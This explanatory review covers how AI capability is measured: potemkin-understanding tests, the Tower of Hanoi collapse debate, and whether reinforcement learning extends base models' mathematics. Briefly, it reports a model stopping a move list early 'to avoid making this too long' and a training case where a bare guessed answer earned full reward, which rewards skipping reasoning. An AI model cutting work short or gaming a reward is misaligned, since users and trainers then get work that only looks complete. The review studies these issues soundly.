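The benchmark covers 12 literary techniques (such as slant rhyme), 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

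When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could recognise examples, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. They report overall failure rates of 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for both writing and editing.

They doubled the first figure because guessing would get half of the recognition questions right, so the models actually got about 27.5% of them wrong. The forum post complains that doubling makes the numbers look bigger. The doubled figure does have a sensible meaning, though. If a model knew some of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest, 27.5% wrong would imply that it had tossed the coin on 55% of the questions. But readers shouldn't compare it directly with the other two rates, which Mancoridis and colleagues did not double. (The forum post halves all three by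 mistake.)

These are the shares of wrong answers without the doubling, averaged over the seven models:

| Domain | Recognising | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising game theory concepts and worst at writing examples of them, while the opposite was true for the biases. A model that lacked a concept should have trouble with both tasks, so something about the tasks must explain many of the failures.

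### Other explanations for the failures

Rhyme depends on sound, but language models receive tokens, so a model must learn pronunciations indirectly from text to know that "lost" rhymes with "frost". A model with a weak grasp of sound could therefore fail at rhyme schemes, and also at haikus, because it would have trouble counting syllables. This doesn't fully explain the example with "soft", because GPT-4o knew that the word didn't rhyme with "out". But checking a rhyme is easier than finding one that also fits the line. "Soft" sounds a bit like "frost" and "lost", so GPT-4o may have matched the wrong lines. Asking it for any word that rhymes with "out", without a poem, would help show whether it had trouble with finding rhymes or with the scheme.

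Some of the prompts also kept the model from writing out its reasoning. GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it sides of 7 and 2, asked for a possible third side and told it to give only the number. Any number between 5 and 9 would have been right, but GPT-4o got it wrong. A person given the same instruction could still work through the steps silently before answering, which a chat model that has to answer at once can't do in writing.

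The study's results for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 partly test this explanation, because the two models share a base model but only R1 reasons before answering. R1 got 9% of the game theory recognition questions wrong, compared with 24% for V3. However, R1 had higher error rates than V3 in recognising biases (41% against 35%) and in editing overall (52% against 36%). Reasoning before answering therefore probably helped with game theory, which involves calculation, but a lack of such reasoning can't explain most of the failures. The two models also differ in the rest of their post-training, which may be why R1 did worse at editing.

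The writing task tested instruction following as well as understanding. A model might be asked to write a paradox about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity". For game theory, it might be asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number is different and exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning no player could do better without another doing worse. Mancoridis and colleagues graded the responses on whether they met the constraints, so a valid example of the concept could fail because a number appeared twice.

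This probably accounts for many of the 71% of failures in game theory. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of these writing tasks but got only 18% of the recognition questions wrong. Its failures seem to come more from trouble with meeting several requirements at once, or with arithmetic, than from not knowing what a zero-sum game is. Grading the concept and the constraints separately would show which explanation is right.

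The high error rate on the recognition task may also partly reflect debatable answers. Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had three psychologists judge whether each writer showed a particular bias. The majority verdict counted as the right answer. One post is by a 19-year-old whose girlfriend hides her phone, and reasonable people could disagree about whether he shows "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people are more selfish than oneself. The models must have had some grasp of the biases, because a panel of psychologists accepted most of the examples the models wrote.

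A human comparison would help with most of these explanations, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not run one. They argue that the tasks were not too hard for people, citing mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. They chose those examples to support this argument, so we can't use them to estimate how often people would fail the rest of the tasks. They did address one formatting problem by excluding recognition answers that lacked the required wording.

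The experiments partly tested the explanation about reasoning by including DeepSeek-R1, and they largely kept formatting errors out of the recognition scores. They did not separate failures to apply a concept from failures to follow the constraints, a poor grasp of sound, or disagreement over the right answers. The 40% failure rates are therefore poor estimates of how often a model lacks a concept it can define.

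### Models that contradict themselves

Mancoridis and colleagues also ran a test that needs no outside grading. They asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then showed each model its own text in a separate query and asked whether it was an example. A model that rejects its own example has contradicted itself, whereas one with a mistaken but stable idea of a slant rhyme would write bad slant rhymes and then accept them.

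Again without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 31%, and DeepSeek-V3 about 6.5%. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, did so 2% and 1.5% of the time.

Consistency isn't enough to show that a model has a concept. Someone who always writes 5-8-5 haikus is consistent but wrong about the form. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself, yet it failed about half of the editing tasks. Either it had stable misconceptions or those tasks required something else. The forum post reports the same pattern in the reasoning models but doesn't explain it.

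A contradiction shows that at least one of a model's two answers was wrong, but the other may be good evidence that the model has the concept. GPT-4o wrongly wrote "soft" but correctly said that it didn't rhyme. A person who says a wrong word and then notices the mistake understands rhyme better than someone who doesn't notice. To interpret a contradiction, an evaluator has to find out which answer was wrong, and that still requires independent marking.

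A second automated test allowed the models to reason at length. Mancoridis and colleagues took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and had the model write five related questions for each, answer them, and grade its own answers. They also had it write versions of its answers with a subtle mistake, to check that it didn't approve everything. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time.

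Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, since a model might also approve wrong answers. They reason that any disagreement between a model's answer and its grade reveals a misunderstanding in one or the other, which seems too strong. In their example, a Claude model wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then graded that answer as wrong. The model may not understand cousins, or it may have miscounted the generations once. The o3-mini results also suggest that the two tests measure different things. o3-mini contradicted itself 1.5% of the time on the first test and 33% on the second, perhaps because subtle mistakes are hard to plant and hard to spot.

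### When a model applies a concept only sometimes

The formal argument assumes that a model has one fixed interpretation, under which each text is either valid or not. A model that gives different answers to the same question has no single fixed interpretation, so evaluators have to describe how often it succeeds and under what conditions.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) poses each question in several wordings and reports two scores. The first, the share of questions the model gets right in at least one wording, is an approximate upper limit on what it knows. The second, the share it gets right in every wording, measures what it knows reliably. Guessing can easily inflate the first score. If a question has four options and five wordings, a model that guesses at random will be right at least once 76% of the time.

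Repeated attempts can also show how a model gets worse when a task changes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) calls the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once its ceiling, and the share it solves every time its floor. If the ceiling falls, the agent can no longer solve some tasks, but if only the floor falls, it can still solve as many tasks, just less reliably. In one condition, the ceiling and floor were 9 to 11 points apart for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and 24 to 26 points apart for the next three strongest models.

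Two models with the same success rate can differ in what they understand, so it helps to look at what their failures have in common. Suppose a model recognises 80% of haikus. If its errors change from one attempt to the next on the same poem, it probably has the right rule but applies it inconsistently. If it always fails on poems with long words, it may be bad at counting syllables. If it always accepts poems about nature and rejects the rest, it doesn't have the concept.

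Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look for such patterns automatically. They use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a label such as "coding syntax". For each feature, they average the model's test scores, giving more weight to items on which the feature is more active. A low average shows that the model does badly on items that involve the feature, but not that a faulty grasp of the concept caused the errors. The method also can't find concepts that have no feature.

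Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured consistency in much newer models, on questions that most people find easy. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The 544 questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models scored 100% when one success was enough and 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants.

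Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail easy questions because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. For the best models, these scores fit inconsistent use better. Occasional random errors could produce the whole drop to 86%. A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The scores are a poor guide to how often models fail everyday questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

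Visual perception failures made up 73% of the wrong answers, so most of the remaining errors weren't about concepts in the usual sense. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path in an image and 23% miscounted objects. Images appear in 58% of the questions, so the models' error rate was roughly twice as high on questions with images as on those without. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text, as we would expect if the models had misread the picture before they started to reason.

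Miscounting is the hardest of these errors to classify. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model that gets it wrong may have failed to see the steam, or may have seen every mug correctly and lost count. Asking the same question about a written description of the mugs would help to tell which.

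## Tower of Hanoi: failing, stopping early or running out of room

A model that gets almost every step right can still fail nearly every time if a task needs hundreds of correct steps in a row. In 2025, researchers argued over what caused such failures on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models might have reached a limit of their reasoning, stopped early, or run out of room for the answer.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the first and the largest disk at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the third peg, then the other N − 1 on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves, M(N), is therefore

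$$M(N)=2M(N-1)+1=2^N-1$$

Three disks take 7 moves, 8 disks take 255 and 10 disks take 1,023. The method is the same for any number of disks, so adding disks makes the solution longer without requiring a new idea.

### The collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The prompt explained the rules, gave a solution for three disks and asked for the complete list of moves. A simulator checked the list. One illegal move meant failure, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest. The researchers analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens. They kept only answers in the requested format, so formatting errors can't explain the low scores.

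Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks when it reasoned before answering. The reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, and their accuracy fell to about zero with a few more. Versions that did not reason first reached that point with fewer disks.

As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning until they neared the size where accuracy collapsed. They then wrote less, although they mostly had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues next put the recursive method in the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a method should take much less work than finding one, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. They concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and could not reliably carry out exact logical steps.

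### Lawsen's reply

Lawsen (2025) replied within days of the paper's release, arguing in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments had mostly measured the limits of the test. Lawsen credited Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was that the token budget limited how many moves the models could list. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a full solution takes about 10 × (2^N − 1). That is about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a model with 64,000 tokens could not list the moves for 13 disks however well it understood the puzzle. But the models collapsed well below that size. The list for 8 disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or about 4% of the budget. Lawsen's first version had assumed that a model would rewrite the whole list at each step, which would have put the limit at 6 or 7 disks, close to where the models failed. After commenters pointed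 out that models don't do this, Lawsen corrected the calculation and accepted that the collapse comes before the limit.

Lawsen then put more weight on models choosing to stop. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". A simulator scores that answer zero, the same as a wrong one, although the model may well have been able to continue correctly. Lawsen gives no figures for how often models did this.

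The strongest objection was to a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. A model that correctly answered that these puzzles were unsolvable would still have scored zero.

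Finally, Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Lawsen reports very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a reliable statistic, and the reply gives no exact scores.

Even with more trials, this result would not show whether a model can carry out the moves itself, which is what Shojaee and colleagues were testing. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could write one largely from memory, and a computer would then carry out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues had also found that giving models the method didn't help, so both results suggest that the models weren't failing for lack of a method.

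### An error at move 40

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They argued that their conclusions still held because the first errors come early. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically comes around move 40 of 255, about 400 tokens into the list (the appendix also gives move 50). With 10 disks, it typically comes within the first 100 or so of 1,023 moves.

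A model that ran out of room, or stopped to save space, would leave a correct but unfinished list. An illegal move at move 40 is a real error, so neither explanation directly accounts for these failures. Saving space could still contribute, because when the answer would be very long, a model may cut its reasoning short and then write the moves with less checking. That would also fit the drop in reasoning near the collapse.

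Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. The model then collapsed at 8 disks, where it had solved 18.2% of attempts with ordinary sampling, so unlucky token choices do not explain the collapse.

Another of their checks is weaker. Critics had suggested that giving models the method made no difference because they already knew it, so Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers swap sides. Accuracy again did not improve. But the pseudocode they supplied tries every possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still had to search for the solution. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how well the model could follow a known solution.

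### How small errors add up

Suppose a model knows the method but occasionally slips. If it gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a slip, then it completes n moves with probability pⁿ:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
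| 10 | 1,023 | Under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Under 0.01% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse on a plot of accuracy against the number of disks. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, propose that genuine algorithmic reasoning should decline gradually and that an abrupt drop suggests pattern matching. But they also use the formula above to explain why accuracy on this puzzle should fall sharply, so an abrupt drop is consistent with either.

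*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate the length of task a model can complete. With 99% accuracy per step, the model's chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps. Raising accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, extends this to 693 steps, about ten times as many.

However, a constant error rate per move doesn't fit the Hanoi results well. If half of all attempts at 8 disks fail by move 40, accuracy is about 98.3% per move. At that rate, a model would complete the 31 moves for 5 disks only 58% of the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always did. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks despite getting past move 100 with 10. Compounding errors explain why long tasks are hard, but something else must have made individual moves less reliable in larger puzzles, even near the start.

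### Asking for a few moves at a time

If long answers caused the failures, shorter ones should prevent them. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves per request and started each new request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still failed consistently at about 8 disks and above.

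Having two copies of the model take turns worked worse, with problems starting at 4 disks. In most trials the copies made only legal moves but got stuck in loops.

The retest is good evidence against the output limit as the main cause, but the shorter requests may have made the moves harder to choose. The researchers made only minor changes to the original prompts, which explain the rules but not the method. In each request after the first, Gemini had to work out what to do next from a half-solved puzzle, whereas a model writing the whole list can follow the method from the beginning. The copies that went round in circles seem to have had this trouble, since they could pick out legal moves but not the ones that led to the goal.

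Results changed more for River Crossing when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini had little difficulty with two or three pairs and a boat that held two, whereas the models in the original study had mostly failed with three or more pairs. Gemini also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. The hardest puzzle had five pairs and a boat that held three.

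So a model can write a correct answer of about 200 steps, but that answer needs little planning. One pair can ferry the other 99 across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings without ever separating an actor from their agent. The five-pair puzzle takes far fewer crossings, but it has few solutions and a wrong crossing is easy to make. Lawsen recognises that the number of steps is a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles, as do Shojaee and colleagues.

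### Supplying the plan

Sinha and colleagues distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that the models tested on Tower of Hanoi had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed in execution.

Forty correct moves are weaker evidence of a plan than they seem. The solution for 8 disks begins with the 31 moves for 5 disks, with two of the pegs swapped. A model that had memorised solutions to small puzzles could get that far without being able to continue.

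Sinha and colleagues' own experiment avoids this problem by removing the need to plan. They gave models a dictionary that matched common words to numbers. On each turn, they gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when models had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best open model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

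The models also became less accurate as they went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and a Tower of Hanoi attempt fails at the first illegal move anyway. Self-conditioning is therefore unlikely to explain much of the Hanoi collapse, unless the models made the damaging mistakes earlier, in their reasoning.

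Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested execution on the Tower of Hanoi. They used 10 disks with shuffled labels, so that a model couldn't copy a memorised solution, and asked for only the first part of the list of moves. They also supplied a simple rule for choosing the disk. When the move number is written in binary, the position of the last 1, counting from the right, gives the disk. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models still collapsed as the requested list got longer.

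Raju and Netrapalli attribute this collapse to the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In their account, small errors in attention build up over a long text until one of them produces a wrong token. A formula based on this idea, with two adjustable numbers, fitted their data well, but the simpler formula, which treats errors as independent, did not.

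They conclude that accumulated errors caused the collapse, not a failure of reasoning. The good fit supports this, but a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit many gradual declines, and they didn't observe the attention errors directly. Another of their experiments gives more direct support. If models lose track of which of many similar tokens to use, labelling the tokens should help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to label each digit in a multiplication with its place value, did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

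### One move per request

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason before answering. In each request, they gave it the method, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move and the resulting position. The model got about one move in a thousand wrong, and in preliminary tests the error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks grew.

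At that rate, a million moves in a row would be hopeless without some way of correcting errors. Meyerson and colleagues repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the repeated attempts are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion votes, so the chance of any error in a million moves is about 0.1%.

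This shows that even a small model could carry out the method one move at a time. The prompt and the surrounding software supplied the method and kept track of the model's place in the solution, so the result doesn't show that the model could have done either itself.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. They first used a program to repair badly formatted answers, but found that these answers often came from confused reasoning. When they discarded them instead, fewer moves got two wrong votes in a row. Lenient marking would have let in more wrong answers here, though it is often a fair way to correct for formatting errors.

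*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compared three ways of having a model solve the puzzle, all with the method included in the prompt. The model wrote one move per request, wrote the whole solution at once, or wrote as many moves as it could and then continued in a new request. The third approach let it stop early without penalty. One move per request generally worked best, although GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could choose how much to write. If stopping early had been the main problem, letting the model continue in a new request should have fixed it.

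On isolated moves in Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time. Most of its errors were in choosing the move, and it was better at updating the position afterwards. These errors are hard to classify because the model had been given the method. They are failures of execution under Sinha and colleagues' definitions, but the model was still wrong about what to do next.

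Checker Jumping produced a different kind of error. Most moves were easy, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time on large boards. They usually chose the right move and then wrote the new board with one checker too many or too few in a long row of identical letters. This looks like the counting trouble that Webb and colleagues blamed for GPT-4's errors on letter strings. Voting can't correct these errors, because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers, which would test the explanation, but they didn't try it. They got o4-mini to solve 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers on each side by having it look several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed.

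### What current models do

Newer models' accuracy still collapses when they have to carry out every step themselves. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help.

The length of task that models can manage has grown, and it varies a lot between models. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a reasoning model could look up and add in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures may not carry over to the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in any order, while each Hanoi move depends on the one before.

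A tool for running code makes a much larger difference. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models, Sol and Opus, had to work through unfamiliar circuits. Without tools, Sol got 1 out of 100 right on the deepest circuits and Opus got none. With a code tool, accuracy was 88%.

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately left tools out, comparing a model that uses them to a student who wants to use software in an exam meant to test their understanding of integration. Leaving tools out is reasonable when testing what a model can work out by itself. An evaluator who wants to know what an AI agent can get done should allow the tools it would normally have, since a test without them could miss most of its ability. Shojaee and colleagues also doubt that a model that can't follow a long series of steps could write complex code or coordinate tools on harder problems.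 The circuit results suggest that such a model can at least have a program carry out the steps.

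## Mathematics: what reinforcement learning adds to a base model

On the Tower of Hanoi, models that reasoned before answering could handle more disks than versions that answered at once. Reasoning models get much of this habit from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answers. Researchers disagree about whether that training teaches a base model mathematics it did not know or makes it more likely to use what it learned in pretraining. If the training mostly does the latter, a base model's low score on a mathematics test is poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

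### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs problems with known answers, but not worked solutions. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each solution with the right final answer and 0 to the others. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the rewarded solutions more probable and the rest less probable. The program checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer by luck gets the full reward.

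Most of the studies below used a method called GRPO, which compares each solution with the others for the same problem. A solution with reward r_i gets the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right solution scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The further a score is from zero, the harder the update pushes.

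If all eight solutions are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this keeps ordinary reinforcement learning from taking a model beyond what it can already do, since problems slightly too hard for it give no signal. That is a good reason to expect the training to bring out existing abilities, but it isn't proof, because practice on easier problems may improve the model until it occasionally solves a harder one and starts to earn rewards for that too.

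### How many attempts to allow

Ordinary accuracy, or pass@1, gives a model one attempt at each problem. To find out whether a model can solve a problem at all, researchers let it try k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. A model with a 2% chance per attempt has about a 73% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts.

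The choice of k can reverse the verdict on two models. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance on every problem in a test, and training raises this to 50% on half of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other half:

| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 8% | 28% | 73% |
| Trained model | 25% | 47% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt but much worse with 64. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of polarisation to explain such reversals in real experiments. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve for this reason.

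In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n attempts, count the c right ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would include at least one right answer:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A model can score high at large k and still be unreliable. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, the score approaches the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving. It proposes counting only the problems that a model solves with at least a chosen probability. With a threshold of 20%, the base model in the table would get credit for none of the problems and the trained model for half.

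A model can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME, an American high-school competition often used to test models, has only 1,000 possible answers, whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would have a 0.1% chance of being right on each attempt, but about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Real models don't guess uniformly, and one that favoured plausible numbers might do better. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming, because a guess will rarely pass a whole set of tests.

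### Base models catch up

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions whose only post-training was reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on all six sets of problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts. Another trained model was nearly 30 points ahead of its base model with one attempt and still fell behind with more.

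Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models had guessed their right answers. They read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six for the base model, leaving aside one unclear case, and four of six for the trained model. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain why the base models caught up, but the evidence is limited because guessing matters most on AIME, where they checked only a handful of problems.

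Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models, which limited what training could achieve. They also found that the trained models' solutions were fairly probable under the base models. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems models could solve.

The trained models' lead at k = 1 may partly reflect a better grasp of the task. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples, to keep the comparison fair, and found that the base models' responses were often badly formatted or made no sense. A base model that ignores the question in half of its attempts will have a low pass@1 however much mathematics it knows, but repeated attempts will make up for this.

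However, people wouldn't usually call a 2% success rate an ability. Harding and Sharadin's definition, from the first section, requires reliable success under some background conditions. A rare success doesn't meet that definition, but it is a reason to look for conditions under which the model succeeds reliably.

Base models can sometimes solve problems that they seem to learn to solve only through reinforcement learning. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, when it always chose its most probable token. With ordinary sampling, the base model answered these problems correctly 23.5% of the time and solved each one at least once within 64 attempts.

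### When training extends the range

Other researchers have found gains that last at large k. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, observe that several of these studies used artificial tasks unlike anything in ordinary pretraining text. The studies that found no gain had used mathematics and programming, which are common online. To test whether this difference explains the disagreement, Zhang and colleagues trained small models (100 million parameters) from scratch, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

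Each computer-generated word problem needed a set number of arithmetic operations. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to separate copies of the model, using a different range of difficulty for each, and tested them on problems with up to 20 operations. A solution counted only if every step and the answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

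On problems of the length covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 and left pass@128 unchanged. But training on longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, consistently raised pass@128, even on tests with 15 to 20 operations. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the 11-to-14 range the edge of competence. They conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities when pretraining has left room for improvement and the training problems are hard but within the model's reach.

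Part of the first result was inevitable, because the base model already solved nearly all the short problems within 128 attempts and its score had almost no room to rise. The base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments had more room to improve on AIME. The second condition better explains most of those experiments, since the trained models had practised on GSM8K and another standard set of mathematics problems, many of them well within the base models' range. It is a weaker explanation for the models that had trained on harder material and were still overtaken.

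In a second experiment, Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested whether reinforcement learning can work on a kind of problem the model never saw in pretraining. They put the same arithmetic into two kinds of story and varied how much of the second kind appeared in pretraining, always in the simplest problems, with two operations. Half of the problems in the later reinforcement learning used the second kind of story. The model failed to transfer its skills to these stories when they made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but with 1% it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Even 1% is a lot of text, about 100 million tokens in a pretraining corpus of 10 billion.

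Cai and colleagues tested a similar idea on five larger models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 on mathematics by 0.5 percentage points. They then tried a curriculum with three rounds. In each round, they found problems at the edge of a model's range, had it learn from a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised average pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models.

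The solutions came from the stronger model, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend a model's range. But about 60 solutions can't contain much mathematics. Cai and colleagues had asked the stronger model to check its own work and to explore several approaches, and the smaller models may mainly have learned these habits. In that case, even this gain would come partly from getting the smaller models to use what they already knew.

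Harder training problems can also do damage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a geometry problem for which a model wrote only "40" in the answer box and nothing else. The answer happened to be right and earned full reward, so training would have encouraged the model to skip the reasoning. In the paper's experiments, medium-difficulty problems produced the largest gains, and a mixture of easy and medium problems did better than the full set.

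### Right answers in the wrong format

A program that marks mathematics has to find the answer first, and it may miss a right one. Du and colleagues therefore marked every response in two ways. The strict score required the right number inside the answer tags that training had rewarded. The lenient score accepted the right number in other formats. Their model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, so this experiment shows what reinforcement learning adds to a chat model. The two runs below had slightly different starting scores:

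| | Strict score | Lenient score | Responses with answer tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the short run | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After the short run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before the long run | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| After the long run | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

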